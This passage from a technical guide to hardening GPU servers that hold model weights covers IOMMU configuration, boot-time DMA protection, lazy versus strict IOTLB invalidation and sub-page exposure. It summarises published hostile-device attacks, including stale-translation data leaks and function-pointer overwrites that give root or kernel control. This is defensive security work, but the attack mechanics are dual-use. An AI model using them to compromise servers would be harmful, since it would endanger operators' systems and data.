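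A late launch reduces this exposure by starting a new chain of measurements after the firmware has finished. On AMD processors, the SKINIT instruction measures a small block of code and jumps to it. 3mdeb's *DEV and IOMMU* (2020) explains that SKINIT also sets up hardware protections, such as blocking interrupts. The processor protects the block from DMA too, but the launched code must extend that protection to the memory it uses next. Intel's equivalent is TXT. When started through TXT and its companion program tboot, Linux forces the IOMMU on, although a boot option can override this, according to a review of Tian's patches.

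### The risk on a server that rarely restarts

An attacker needs only one restart, so even a server that restarts twice a year is exposed. Hostile firmware on a card can wait months for that restart, and a kernel it alters keeps running until the next one. The DGX B300 has at least 29 devices with their own firmware, counting its drives and management controller. Even if an IOMMU fully confines all of them while Linux runs, any one of them could bypass its restrictions at the next boot.

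Eclypsium describes how an attacker could do this without physical access to the server. Malware on the server uses a vulnerable driver to install hostile firmware on a network card, and the card attacks memory during the next boot. However, Eclypsium's tests and the attack by Morgan and colleagues both used boards fitted or connected by hand. A remote attacker must first defeat the card's signature checks.

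The danger is greatest when a provider rents out whole servers, because one customer may have had enough control to change a card's firmware before the provider restarts the machine and the next customer loads a model. These providers should require memory protection during boot when they buy servers. For an operator that runs only its own software and verifies card firmware, boot protection is less urgent than restricting the devices' memory access once Linux is running.

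### What to ask a server vendor

A screenshot of the firmware menu is not sufficient evidence, and neither is an operating system's report that pre-boot protection is present. Both showed protection on the faulty boards. The vendor should answer for the exact server model and firmware version:

- **When does protection begin, and what protects memory before the IOMMU is on?** Accept a boot log or register dump showing that protection was active before any bridge forwarded DMA.
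- **Does it cover every internal slot, drive bay and built-in device?** Accept test results from an FPGA board in each kind of connector, with attempted reads and writes at several points in the boot.
- **Which devices have exceptions or reserved memory?** Ask for the full list, with a reason for each entry. An empty exception list is best.
- **What happens at ExitBootServices?** If the firmware turns the IOMMU off, ask whether the vendor has tested `efi=disable_early_pci_dma` with the cards on the order.
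- **Do the four flaws in VU#382314 affect this model?** Accept a written statement that names the model and the first corrected firmware version.

A read in the FPGA test could fail simply because the board isn't working, so the vendor should first show the same board reading memory with protection off. With protection on, Intel's firmware code can log the address of each blocked request and the device that sent it. Those entries should match the test board's attempts. The operator should repeat the test on one server after each firmware update, since an update can change the defaults.

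## Turning address translation on and confirming that it covers every device

After the firmware hands control to the Linux kernel, the kernel determines whether the IOMMU restricts any device. A server can end up in one of four states, and in three of them a hostile network card can read and write all of the host's memory.

| State | What Linux shows | What the card can reach in host memory |
|---|---|---|
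| Disabled in firmware | No description of an IOMMU, no IOMMU groups | Everything |
| Enabled in firmware, unused by the kernel | A description, but no groups | Everything |
| Passthrough | Groups of type `identity` | Everything |
| Translation | Groups of type `DMA` or `DMA-FQ` | Pages mapped for the card, plus any region the firmware reserved for it |

The firmware describes the IOMMU to the operating system in a table called DMAR on Intel machines and IVRS on AMD machines. Huang explains in *An Introduction to IOMMU Infrastructure in the Linux Kernel* that disabling the IOMMU in the firmware menu removes this table. The kernel then can't find the IOMMU, and no boot option can enable it.

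Passthrough is the state most easily mistaken for full protection. Huang notes that when the host itself uses a device, the address the device sends is the physical address, just as it is with the IOMMU off. Linux kernel documentation describes the `identity` type, which passthrough uses, as "Maximum performance but zero protection". Yet the boot log still shows an IOMMU, every device has a group, and the host can hand devices to virtual machines, which it can't do safely with the IOMMU off.

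### Who decides the state

Several settings interact, roughly in this order:

1. The firmware setting comes first, because nothing else matters without the DMAR or IVRS table.
2. The kernel's build options set the defaults. One controls whether Linux starts Intel's IOMMU at all, and another chooses between translation and passthrough. According to the help text in the Linux Kernel Driver DataBase's *CONFIG_IOMMU_DEFAULT_PASSTHROUGH*, passthrough applies to "trusted" devices, but Linux normally counts every internal card as trusted.
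3. Boot parameters override the build options. `intel_iommu=on` starts Intel's IOMMU. `iommu.passthrough=0` selects translation and `iommu.passthrough=1` selects passthrough. Many guides still use the older forms, `iommu=nopt` and `iommu=pt`.
4. Individual devices can differ from the general setting. The kernel has built-in exceptions, called quirks, and an administrator can change a group's mode by writing to its `type` file. Linux kernel documentation allows this only while no driver is using the device.
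5. A driver can ask for different treatment. VFIO, which hands devices to virtual machines, gives a device its own domain even if the host's default is passthrough. Deacon, who introduced `iommu.passthrough`, intended this combination: host devices skip translation for speed, and VFIO keeps it for isolation.

Operators should set the mode explicitly, since a kernel update can change a default. An Intel server needs both `intel_iommu=on` and `iommu.passthrough=0`. An AMD server normally needs only `iommu.passthrough=0`. Starting with Linux 7.3, the new firmware flag can keep translation off even when these parameters are set.

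Some compliance checks test for the wrong parameter. ATO Pathways' *IOMMU configuration directive*, a rule for hardening Linux servers, requires only `iommu=force`. According to Linux kernel documentation, this parameter makes Linux use a hardware IOMMU even when it isn't needed, for example on a machine with little memory. `iommu=force` doesn't start an Intel IOMMU that the kernel leaves off by default or change passthrough to translation. A server could therefore pass the check in any of the three unprotected states.

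### Current defaults

The IOMMU is on by default on AMD systems, according to AMD's *Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)*. On Arm, translation was the default under Deacon's original parameter, but a distribution can now build its kernel with a different default. The default varies most among Intel servers.

Kernel developers argued over this difference in March 2026. Li, in *[PATCH] iommu/amd*, proposed making passthrough the default on AMD. Li, who works at Baidu, pointed out that translation slows networking and storage, that many manuals already recommend `iommu=pt`, and that Intel systems often run with the IOMMU off. Robin Murphy, who works on the kernel's IOMMU code, rejected the patch, replying that even lazy mode provides nearly all of the IOMMU's protection and that the patch would silently make AMD systems less secure. Murphy has the better argument for a server holding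 model weights, because passthrough removes all the protection for host devices, while lazy mode leaves only a short period of stale access.

Ubuntu's developers turned Intel's IOMMU on while preparing version 22.04, then turned it off again after graphics problems. According to Ubuntu's *disable Intel DMA remapping by default*, users who need it can boot with `intel_iommu=on`. Righi (2024, *APPLIED*) turned it back on for 24.04, expecting most of the problem hardware to have been fixed or retired. *GPUThor* describes a disabled IOMMU as a common Ubuntu default, which fits Intel machines running 22.04's original kernel better than those running 24.04.

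For Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) 10, the kernel configuration that AlmaLinux published in April 2026 selects lazy translation on both x86 and Arm. This setting has no effect unless the IOMMU is on, and on Intel it is probably off by default. Snitselaar opened a Red Hat task, *What would be performance impact of enabling Intel IOMMU by default*, to measure how changing the RHEL 10 default would affect performance, and the task is still marked unresolved. Snitselaar also booted machines with `intel_iommu=on` to test a related change to the RHEL 9 kernel.

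The entries below for RHEL 8 and SUSE Linux Enterprise Server (SLES) 15 come from Huang's 2021 list, so operators should check them against the installed kernel.

| System | Intel server | AMD server |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu 22.04, original kernel | Off | Translation |
| Ubuntu 24.04 | Translation | Translation |
| RHEL 8 | Passthrough, once the IOMMU is on | Passthrough |
| RHEL 10 | Probably off; translation once on | Translation |
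| SLES 15 SP1 and later | Passthrough, once the IOMMU is on | Passthrough |

Cloud and vendor images can differ from the standard release in their kernel defaults and boot parameters. Ubuntu's 6.8 kernel for Google Cloud used passthrough by default to work around a bug. After a firmware update fixed the bug, passthrough caused some of Google's machines to hang at boot. In April, Whitfield (2026), in *[SRU][J:linux-gcp-6.8][PATCH 0/1] Disable IOMMU Passthrough by default*, proposed removing the setting. Starting with RHEL 8.5, Red Hat added a boot parameter to its Arm images for Amazon's cloud to select lazy mode.

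NVIDIA's system image, DGX OS, is based on Ubuntu, but its default IOMMU mode may differ from Ubuntu's because Ubuntu builds separate kernels for NVIDIA systems. NVIDIA's *Platform Software Patches and Configurations* lists the kernel options needed to assign GPUs to virtual machines on Arm-based Grace processors, but doesn't give the default mode for DGX OS. Operators should check the mode on the running machine.

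### What translation can miss

Even with translation on, a kernel quirk can exempt a device without appearing in the boot parameters. Kao's *Random flickering with Intel i915 (Comet Lake and Kaby Lake)* describes screens that flickered after Ubuntu turned on Intel's IOMMU. The fix, released for Ubuntu 24.04 in kernel 6.8.0-53, exempts the integrated graphics in Comet Lake and Kaby Lake processors. Few GPU servers use these chips, but the same mechanism could exempt any device.

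AMD's driver can also exempt devices. *How to properly enable IOMMU on Linux?*, a forum discussion, recommends `amd_iommu=force_isolation` to prevent this, but warns that since Linux 6.13 the option has caused black screens with some newer AMD GPUs. Operators should test the option on one server first.

The firmware can request that Linux map a region of memory one-to-one for a particular device, often so that the device can keep sharing data with the firmware. The device can access that region, including any secrets or code stored there, for as long as the mapping lasts. Each IOMMU group has a `reserved_regions` file that gives the start, end and type of such regions, with `direct` marking a one-to-one mapping. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the file may not list them all. Linux treats some regions as "relaxable" and can drop their mappings when it hands the device to a virtual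 machine.

User-space drivers, which let an ordinary program control a network card or drive directly, create another gap. VFIO normally gives a program access to a device only if the IOMMU can confine it. Its no-IOMMU mode removes this condition, so both the program and the device can reach all of memory. The kernel still puts the device in a group, named `vfio-noiommu`, so a device having a group doesn't prove that an IOMMU is in use. A production GPU server should not need this mode.

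Finally, devices in the same group share a domain, and therefore one set of mappings, by default. If a network card and a drive are in one group, each can read the other's buffers. Hypervisors also often put all of a virtual machine's devices in a single domain. The `type` file still shows translation in both cases. Each group's `devices` directory lists its members, and any group with more than one should be checked for this sharing.

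### When a hypervisor controls the tables

On bare metal, the host kernel writes the IOMMU's tables and can map one buffer at a time. When a hypervisor assigns a device to a virtual machine, the hypervisor writes the tables. It has no information about which buffers the guest's driver will use, so it maps all of the guest's memory, including any model weights in the page cache.

The guest's kernel usually can't prevent this because it has no IOMMU to program. Boot parameters such as `iommu.passthrough=0` then have no effect inside the guest, even if the host is using translation correctly. The customer has to ask the provider how the host is configured.

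Some hypervisors offer the guest a virtual IOMMU. The guest's tables then translate the device's address into a guest physical address, and the hypervisor's tables translate that into a host physical address. For example, 0xffe45000 might first become 0x1c3a2000 and then 0x5c3a2000. This lets the guest map individual buffers again, but a malicious hypervisor can still change its own tables.

Virtual IOMMUs can also cause problems at the memory sizes common in GPU servers. Red Hat's *RHEL assumes 64-bit or 48-bit iommu address space* describes RHEL 9 locking up on VMware machines with AMD processors and at least 3 TiB of memory. VMware's virtual IOMMU assumed 40-bit addresses, which cover only 1 TiB, while RHEL assumed at least 48 bits.

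AMD's SEV-SNP is designed to protect guests from a malicious hypervisor by encrypting their memory and checking who owns each page. The processor keeps a Reverse Map Table with a 16-byte entry for every 4 KB page of physical memory, or about 8 GB on a 2 TB server (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*). Each entry records which guest owns the page, if any, and the guest physical address where it belongs.

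The IOMMU checks this table when a device uses DMA. If the target is a guest's private page, the IOMMU blocks the request, even if the hypervisor has mapped that page for the device. Without this check, the hypervisor could use a device to read or overwrite the encrypted page. Requests to the hypervisor's own pages and to pages the guest has chosen to share can go through.

A guest using SEV-SNP therefore keeps its weights in private pages and copies data through shared pages when a device needs it. A hostile network card can still read or change anything in the shared pages, so the guest must encrypt sensitive data before putting it there. The ownership check doesn't protect the host's own memory, which depends on ordinary address translation.

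Newer AMD processors can make an exception through Trusted I/O. Once the device has proved its identity to the guest and the guest has checked the device's firmware, the device can access private memory directly. Asad and colleagues present this as a way to avoid the extra copying. With direct access, though, an attacker who later exploits a flaw in the approved firmware may be able to reach the weights.

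### Finding the unconfined device

Consider a fictional Intel server, gpu-07, running Linux directly on the hardware. Its operator has set both recommended boot parameters. These are the relevant lines of its boot log, shortened and numbered:

```
1  Command line: ... ro intel_iommu=on iommu.passthrough=0
2  ACPI: DMAR 0x000000006F5E2000 000448
3  DMAR: IOMMU enabled
4  DMAR: RMRR base: 0x0000007a000000 end: 0x0000007a3fffff
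5  iommu: Default domain type: Translated (set via kernel command line)
6  iommu: DMA domain TLB invalidation policy: lazy mode
7  pci 0000:53:00.0: Adding to iommu group 41
8  pci 0000:9a:00.0: Adding to iommu group 57
```

Line 1 confirms that the server booted with the intended parameters. Line 2 shows that the firmware supplied a DMAR table, which rules out the first state.

Linux prints line 3 when it reads `intel_iommu=on`, so the line would also appear in passthrough mode and doesn't confirm that device addresses are being translated. Line 4 shows a region that the firmware marks for one-to-one mapping. The region is 0x7a3fffff − 0x7a000000 + 1 bytes, or 4 MiB.

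Line 5 is the most useful because it shows that translation is the default. On a server in passthrough mode, it would read "Passthrough" instead. Line 6 shows that the kernel removes old translations in batches.

Lines 7 and 8 place the DPU and a network card in groups. They look equally reassuring, but they don't give either group's mode. For that, the operator lists every device with its group and the current contents of the group's `type` file:

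| Address | Device | Driver | Group | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16:00.0 | NVMe drive | nvme | 12 | `DMA-FQ` |
| 1b:00.0 | GPU | nvidia | 18 | `DMA-FQ` |
| 53:00.0 | DPU, first port | mlx5_core | 41 | `DMA-FQ` |
| 53:00.1 | DPU, second port | mlx5_core | 42 | `DMA-FQ` |
| 9a:00.0 | Network card | mlx5_core | 57 | `identity` |
| c4:00.0 | Management controller | ast | 63 | `DMA-FQ` |

The drive, the GPU and both DPU ports use lazy translation, which Linux shows as `DMA-FQ`. The network card at 9a:00.0 is in passthrough mode, so it can reach all of host memory. The management controller uses translation, but its `reserved_regions` file lists the 4 MiB region from line 4 as `direct`. The operator should ask the vendor what the firmware keeps there.

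The operator traces the network card's setting to a performance script that runs after boot. The script detaches the card's driver, writes `identity` to group 57's `type` file and reattaches the driver. The boot log was accurate when Linux wrote it, but the script changed the setting afterward. The operator removes the change from the script and restarts the server. Changing the mode back without a restart would confine the card from then on, but it wouldn't undo anything the card had already done to the kernel.

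Once all the start-up services have finished, the operator repeats the listing and compares it with the full list of PCIe devices. A device with no group is also a problem, because Linux isn't using an IOMMU to confine it. For devices that VFIO has taken over, the `type` file shows only the group's default mode, so the operator must check the settings of the hypervisor or user-space driver instead.

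## Choosing between lazy and strict removal of device access

Most of the devices in gpu-07 use lazy translation, so they can still reach some buffers after the kernel has unmapped them. The boot parameter `iommu.strict=1` prevents this by selecting strict mode. In one hardware test, strict mode cut network throughput by 29%. The choice depends on what a device can do with the lingering access and on how much of the server's traffic involves unmapping.

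### The invalidation queue

Once the DPU at 53:00.0 has filled its packet buffer, the kernel can quickly delete the page-table entry for 0xffe45000, because the page table is in ordinary memory. The kernel can't edit the IOTLB directly, so it has to send the IOMMU a command to purge the cached translation.

*True IOMMU Protection from DMA Attacks* (Markuze, Morrison and Tsafrir, 2016) describes how this works on Intel processors. The kernel writes commands into the invalidation queue, a circular list in memory that the IOMMU reads. To find out when a purge has finished, the kernel adds a second command that makes the IOMMU write to a chosen memory location. The processor core then checks that location repeatedly until the value changes, and does no other work in the meantime.

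The purge is slow partly because the IOMMU must fetch the command from memory. Rajapaksha and colleagues add that the IOMMU may have to search up to three caches of upper-level page table entries.

The delay can be much worse when several cores share the queue, because only one can hold its lock at a time. With 16 cores receiving packets over a 40 Gb/s link, Markuze and colleagues measured 2.7 microseconds per packet for the purge and about 70 microseconds waiting for the lock.

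### Why Linux purges in batches

Linux began batching IOTLB purges in 2008, when Gross's patch *PCI* changed the driver for Intel's IOMMU. The driver now collected unmapped addresses in a list and purged the IOTLB after 250 addresses or 10 milliseconds. In Gross's test, which sent a stream of small packets, batching recovered 15 to 20% of the performance lost to the IOMMU. Gross acknowledged that batching weakened the protection "a bit" and added the option `intel_iommu=strict` to turn batching off.

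The original list became a bottleneck itself because all cores shared it. The Linux kernel now gives each core its own flush queue for each domain, with room for 256 entries. The flush queue is the kernel's waiting list and is separate from the IOMMU's invalidation queue. When a flush queue fills up or a 10-millisecond timer runs out, the kernel purges every cached translation in that domain. The kernel doesn't reuse the IOVA 0xffe45000 for another mapping before then, but it can reuse the physical page at 0x5c3a2000 immediately.

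If each entry covers one page, a full queue exposes

256 × 4,096 bytes = 1,048,576 bytes, or about 1 MB.

The true figure can be higher, because one entry can cover a buffer of many pages. With 64 KB buffers, a queue exposes 16 MB. The figure can also be lower, because a stale translation works only while it remains in the IOTLB. Rajapaksha and colleagues cite a real IOTLB that holds 32 translations, which would limit the device to 128 KB at any moment if each covers a 4 KB page. The device has some control over which 128 KB, since it can keep a translation in the cache by using it regularly.

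Heavy traffic shortens the gap. If one core unmapped single pages at 200 Gb/s, it would fill its queue in about 42 microseconds. With light traffic, a translation can stay usable for the full 10 milliseconds. A hostile card can influence its own traffic, so a defender should assume 10 milliseconds. A card with a 63 GB/s link needs only about 17 microseconds to read 1 MB.

The kernel's source also contains a queue of 32,768 entries with a timeout of one second. Schnelle (2023) added it for virtual machines on IBM's s390 mainframes, so it doesn't affect GPU servers with Intel, AMD or Arm processors.

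### Changing data after a check

The direction of the original transfer determines what a device can do with a stale translation. The DPU's buffer was for receiving a packet, so the mapping allowed writes. If the packet is still in page 0x5c3a2, the DPU can change it after the host's firewall has approved it. If the kernel has reused the page for other data, the DPU can overwrite that data.

Markuze and colleagues accidentally crashed Linux while using lazy removal, when a bug in their own software overwrote a buffer within 10 microseconds of unmapping.

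An attacker who controls a network card could use a stale translation to help take over the kernel. *Characterizing, Exploiting, and Detecting DMA Code Injection Vulnerabilities* (Markuze, Vargaftik and colleagues, 2021) examines a record that Linux stores in the same buffer as each network packet. The record can lead the kernel to a function that it calls when it discards the packet. A well-written driver unmaps the buffer before the kernel fills in this record, and filling it in should erase anything the card wrote there. In lazy mode, the card can write to the record again afterwards through the stale translation. The attacker also needs to learn a kernel memory address.

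### Reading another device's data

If the original buffer was for sending, the stale IOMMU translation lets the device read the page. Linux tends to reuse recently freed pages first, because their contents are probably still in the processor's cache. The page may therefore hold new data while the device can still read it.

Rajapaksha and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024, in what they believe was the first published exploit of lazy mode. They used QEMU, which emulates a computer's hardware in software, and edited its code for an ordinary network card, Intel's 82574L, to make the card hostile. The emulated machine had an Intel IOMMU, two processor cores and 1 GB of memory, and ran Linux 6.4.0 in lazy mode. Its other device was a SATA drive, which they had filled with a recognisable marker value.

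Two standard benchmark programs kept the card and the drive busy. The card remembered the IOVAs of buffers it had legitimately read. After each legitimate access, it picked one of those addresses at random and tried to read it again. A successful leak went as follows:

1. The driver mapped physical address 0xe670000 for the card to read, at IOVA 0xff528000.
2. The card read the buffer. The driver unmapped the buffer and freed the memory, but the translation stayed in the IOTLB.
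3. The kernel gave the same memory to the drive, at IOVA 0xbfe9d000, and the drive wrote file data there.
4. The card read 0xff528000 again. The IOMMU used the old translation, and the card received the drive's data.
5. The kernel purged the translations in the card's domain, and later those in the drive's domain.

The leak came through the card's own old mapping, so giving the card and the drive separate domains didn't prevent it. Strict mode would have prevented it if applied to the card, but not if applied only to the drive. An operator who can't run every device in strict mode should therefore use it for the devices most likely to be compromised.

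The card's unauthorized reads consistently contained the marker value. But some of those leaks occurred because the card and the drive had buffers in the same page, which exposes data in strict mode too.

The emulated IOTLB held 1,024 translations, far more than the 32 mentioned above, and Rajapaksha and colleagues left testing with a real device for future work. The weakness is real, since it follows from the way Linux uses the IOMMU, but it isn't yet known how often the attack would succeed on a busy server with 2 TB of memory and many more cores.

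Reading old pages that the card can still access is a poor way to steal a whole model. The card can't control what the kernel puts in those pages, so it would collect scattered fragments of the weights as they passed through memory. Passwords and encryption keys are more realistic targets because a single page can hold one. Control of the kernel would be even more useful to an attacker, since it gives direct access to the weight files.

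### What strict mode costs

Rajapaksha and colleagues also measured the delay on real servers, by recording how many clock cycles the IOMMU took to process one purge command.

| Processor | Average | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon Silver 4314, 2.4 GHz | 2,548 cycles (1.06 µs) | 1,652 cycles | 24,394 cycles |
| AMD EPYC 7402P, 2.8 GHz | 6,968 cycles (2.49 µs) | 420 cycles | 38,010 cycles |

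They then connected two of the Intel machines with a 200 Gb/s link and ran 16 network streams in parallel. Throughput was 197.9 Gb/s with no IOMMU, 197.7 Gb/s in lazy mode and 140.4 Gb/s in strict mode. Lazy mode barely reduced throughput in this test, but strict mode reduced it by 29% compared with lazy mode.

Given the delay per purge, it is surprising that the loss wasn't larger. A 200 Gb/s link carries 25 GB per second, or about 6.1 million pages of 4 KB. If the kernel purged each page singly, the waiting would come to

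6.1 million × 1.06 µs ≈ 6.5 seconds for every second of traffic.

A single core could never keep up, but several cores can process traffic at once, so part of the waiting overlaps with useful work on other cores. The kernel also waits only once for each buffer it unmaps, even if the buffer spans many pages. Network cards can handle data in segments of up to 64 KB, and one purge per segment would reduce the waiting to about 0.4 seconds. Drivers can avoid more purges by keeping and reusing mappings, which *Overcoming the IOTLB wall for multi-100-Gbps Linux-based networking* calls a common optimisation. Rajapaksha and colleagues didn't measure how much each of these contributed, so a server with smaller buffers or a different driver could lose much more or much less than 29%.

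The throughput results may not apply to AMD machines. The test used only Intel machines, and the average purge took more than twice as long on the AMD processor as on the Intel one.

### Cheaper ways to end stale access

Linux already applies strict mode selectively. According to the kernel's help text, devices marked as untrusted always get strict mode, along with bounce buffers, which prevent them from accessing other data in the same page. On Rajapaksha and colleagues' Intel machines, strict mode with bounce buffers reached 67% of lazy mode's throughput, compared with 71% for strict mode alone. The weakness of this policy for a GPU server is that Linux normally treats every internal card as trusted.

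Other proposals avoid the purge by leaving memory mapped. Markuze and colleagues' 2016 design gives each device a permanent set of shadow buffers, and the kernel copies data between these and its own memory. Copying a 1,500-byte packet took 0.11 microseconds, compared with 0.61 for a purge on a single core, but the advantage disappeared at 64 KB. For very large buffers, the design copies only the partly filled pages at each end and maps the rest in strict mode.

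Shadow buffers can retain old data, so an attacker who hijacks a card already in use can read what the kernel sent through it earlier. This isn't a breach under the 2016 design's threat model, which treats the device as hostile from the start. On a GPU server, the old data could include pieces of the model weights.

*DAMN* (Markuze, Smolyar and colleagues, 2018) removed most of the copying for network traffic by using a memory allocator that places packets in permanently mapped pages from the start. The kernel copies only the parts of a received packet that it needs to inspect, usually the headers. The network card can still change the remaining data until the kernel copies it to the receiving program, a copy it would make anyway. This gives the card no new power, because it could have delivered the altered data in the first place.

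The 2018 tests compared all four schemes on a 28-core server with two 100 Gb/s ports:

| Scheme | Throughput relative to no IOMMU | Suitable traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy mode | 90% | Any, with stale access |
| Strict mode | 58% | Any |
| Shadow buffers | 80%, using twice the processor time | Any, though large buffers need separate treatment |
| DAMN | About 90% | Network traffic that the kernel handles |

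Shadow buffers used up the server's memory bandwidth in these tests. An unrelated program running at the same time took 1.44 times as long, which would be a serious drawback on a server that also prepares data for GPUs. DAMN doesn't work for files in the page cache, since the drive could keep changing them after the kernel had read them. It doesn't cover RDMA either. The 2018 version was a research prototype for Linux 4.7.

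Rajapaksha and colleagues propose adding a marker bit to every IOTLB entry. When the kernel unmaps a buffer, it writes the IOVA and the device's requester ID to a register in the IOMMU, and the IOMMU marks the matching translation as unusable. The slow purge can then wait for the next batch. In QEMU, throughput was 3.95 Gb/s, which was 12.7% higher than in strict mode (3.51 Gb/s) but lower than in lazy mode (4.73 Gb/s). The marker bit also stopped the leaks caused by stale translations.

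The speed result is weak evidence for real hardware, because QEMU carries out both the purge and the marking in software, and their relative speed on a chip could be quite different. Operators can't add the marker bit to existing hardware, because it requires a new IOMMU design. *DMAAUTH*, a 2024 proposal that addresses the same gap in lazy mode, also needs new hardware to check every transfer.

A software change looks more promising. *Fast & Safe IO Memory Protection* (Rubin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that small changes to the operating system nearly eliminated the overhead of strict protection. According to the project's page, xlab-uiuc's *F&S*, the kernel gives the buffers in each ring neighbouring IOVAs so that it can unmap all the pages of one transfer together. It invalidates the IOMMU's page-table caches only when the table's structure changes. The published patch is for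 Linux 6.0.3, so to use it on a newer kernel, an operator would have to adapt and maintain it. For most operators, the practical choice is still between the two modes Linux provides.

### Memory that stays mapped

The choice between lazy and strict mode makes no difference to memory while it stays mapped, and on a GPU server this can include most of the sensitive data. A program that uses RDMA registers its memory once, usually at the start of a job, and the network card can access that memory until the program cancels the registration or exits.

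Suppose a serving program registers 140 GB of host memory to receive weights from another server. If the program runs for three weeks, the card can read the entire region throughout that time, and copying it once takes just over two seconds. Strict mode doesn't shorten that access, because there is nothing to purge until the job ends.

Some InfiniBand cards are an exception because they can handle missing pages, so the program doesn't have to pin its memory. *Handling of Memory Page Faults during Virtual-Address RDMA* (2025) describes how the driver withdraws a memory region from such a card by updating the translation tables that the card uses and sending an invalidation, which the card acknowledges. This works if the card behaves correctly, but hostile firmware could acknowledge the invalidation and keep the old translation. The host can rely on the withdrawal only if its own IOMMU also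 removes the card's access.

Strict mode on the host also has almost no effect when a device is assigned to a virtual machine, because the hypervisor leaves the guest's memory mapped.

One benefit of permanent mappings is that they reduce the performance loss from strict mode. RDMA traffic doesn't unmap memory for each transfer, so the 29% loss doesn't apply to it. Strict mode still slows ordinary network connections and storage.

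The overhead of strict removal should be manageable for storage. Loading a 140 GB model involves about 34 million pages. If the kernel purged each page separately, at the Intel average, the waiting would total about 36 seconds of processor time per load, spread over several cores. Drives normally transfer more than one page at a time, so the real delay should be much shorter. Markuze and colleagues likewise expected little overhead for GPUs, which transfer large buffers relatively infrequently.

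### Setting the mode and checking it

A server that holds model weights should start in strict mode, especially if its heavy traffic uses RDMA. The operator can then measure model loading and ordinary network traffic under realistic load. If the slowdown is unacceptable, the operator should consider lazy mode for the drives and GPUs first, and keep the DPUs and network cards strict for as long as possible. On a shared cluster where users run their own GPU programs, the GPUs should stay strict as well.

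Lazy mode is a reasonable compromise for a server that depends on very fast ordinary network connections, and it is still far safer than passthrough.

`iommu.strict=1` selects strict mode for the whole server. It doesn't turn the IOMMU on or override passthrough, so the operator should keep the two parameters that gpu-07 already has. The parameter originally applied only to Arm. Murphy (2021), in *iommu*, documented that it now also applied to x86, and that an explicit request for strict mode overrides the older Intel and AMD options. Kernels that predate this change need the older option, such as `intel_iommu=strict`.

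On gpu-07, line 6 of the boot log should then read "strict mode", and each group's `type` file should show `DMA` instead of `DMA-FQ`. An operator can mix the two modes by setting individual groups through the same file. These checks cover only the IOMMU's own cache. *iommu* (Lu, 2021) notes that a device with its own translation cache may hold stale entries there too.

Strict mode also helps operators detect a card that tries to use an address after its access has been removed. In lazy mode, the card may still receive the data, and nothing appears in the log. In strict mode, the IOMMU blocks the request and reports a fault, unless another mapping still covers that address. A few faults soon after the switch to strict mode may come from a faulty driver that had gone unnoticed. If a network card repeatedly tries to reach addresses it used moments earlier, that matches the behaviour of Rajapaksha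 and colleagues' hostile card, and the operator should take the server out of service until someone has examined the card's firmware.

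## Limiting what a device can do with memory it is allowed to use

Strict mode doesn't limit what a device does with a buffer before the kernel unmaps it. A hostile device can read or change unrelated data on the same page as the buffer. It can also write false values that cause its own driver to damage the kernel. The IOMMU blocks neither attack, because every request goes to a page that the kernel has mapped for the device.

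### What shares a page with a packet

The DPU can also write to the other 2,596 bytes on the packet's page. This is an example of sub-page exposure, in which a device can access unrelated data that shares a page with its buffer.

What those bytes contain depends on how the driver gets its buffers. Network drivers often use buffers of 2,048 bytes, so two fit on a page. Leaving aside the small gap that drivers usually keep in front of a packet, the page looks like this:

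| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,499 | The packet at 0x5c3a2000 |
| 1,500 to 2,047 | Padding and the kernel's record about the packet |
| 2,048 to 4,095 | A second packet buffer at 0x5c3a2800, or other kernel data |

Suppose the second half is another packet buffer. The kernel has mapped the first buffer at 0xffe45000, as before, and the second at 0xffe46800. Both IOVAs map to physical page 0x5c3a2. When a packet arrives in the second buffer, the kernel unmaps 0xffe46800, purges the translation and passes the packet to the firewall. The first buffer has not yet received a packet, so its mapping remains. The DPU can therefore write to 0xffe45800, which maps to 0x5c3a2800, and change the packet after the firewall has approved it.

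Markuze and colleagues explain that Linux's allocator for packet buffers cuts them one after another from a larger region, usually 32 KB, so consecutive buffers in a ring often share a page. After one packet is finished, the mapping that remains for another buffer on the page also exposes the finished packet's record, which an attacker can use to make the kernel run a function of their choice. Strict mode removes the stale translation to that record, but the device can still reach it through the other buffer's mapping.

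### A hostile card that works normally

Simple DMA tools send memory requests without behaving like a real device, so no driver maps buffers for them and a properly configured IOMMU blocks the requests. *Thunderclap* (Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues, 2019) describes a hostile network card that worked like a real one. The card used an Intel Arria 10 FPGA with an Arm processor, which ran QEMU's software model of the Intel 82574L. The operating system loaded its usual driver, exchanged packets with the card and mapped buffers for it. The card could then search every page it had access to.

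The board could also let an attacker target the weakest driver available, because a PCIe device reports its own model number and the operating system loads the matching driver.

The team used nine machines, mostly laptops and desktops, and one had a server Xeon. Only macOS turned the IOMMU on by default, so they turned it on for Linux and FreeBSD. Several results involve function pointers, which are stored addresses of code that the kernel will run.

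| System | Use of the IOMMU | What the board could reach | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 7, 8.1 and 10 | None, or only for an optional feature of the Enterprise edition | All or almost all memory | Version 1803 of Windows 10 confined Thunderbolt devices on newly shipped machines |
| macOS 10.10 to 10.13 | One set of mappings for all devices | Other cards' traffic and, before 10.12.4, usable function pointers | Version 10.12.4 scrambled the function pointers |
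| FreeBSD 11, TrueOS 10.3 | Separate mappings for each device | Function pointers in packet buffers | The project considered hostile devices outside its threat model |
| Ubuntu 16.04, Fedora 25, RHEL 7.1 | Separate mappings for each device | Unrelated kernel data on shared pages | Linux 5.0 turned the IOMMU on for Thunderbolt ports |

On macOS, the board read the plaintext of a VPN connection running over a different network card, because macOS decrypted the packets in place, in memory every device could access. The board also obtained a root shell by overwriting a function pointer that macOS stored beside packet data. macOS loads its kernel at a random address to make such attacks harder, but its storage and USB drivers exposed kernel addresses in pages open to all devices. A similar attack on TrueOS was easier in this respect, because FreeBSD didn't randomise the kernel's address.

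Linux blocked the same attack by keeping the main function pointers for packets on separate pages from the packet data. But on Fedora 25, receive buffers of 2 KB shared pages with other 2 KB pieces of memory used elsewhere in the kernel. One piece held a table of functions for rewriting network addresses. A hostile card could change that table to send the server's traffic to an attacker.

In another test on Linux, the board never reported that it had finished sending packets. Linux therefore left the buffers mapped while it reused the rest of their pages. The board could read messages between local programs, VPN plaintext and enough kernel addresses to undo the randomisation. Strict mode wouldn't have helped, because the kernel had no reason to unmap the buffers. (A separate attack used ATS to bypass the IOMMU altogether.)

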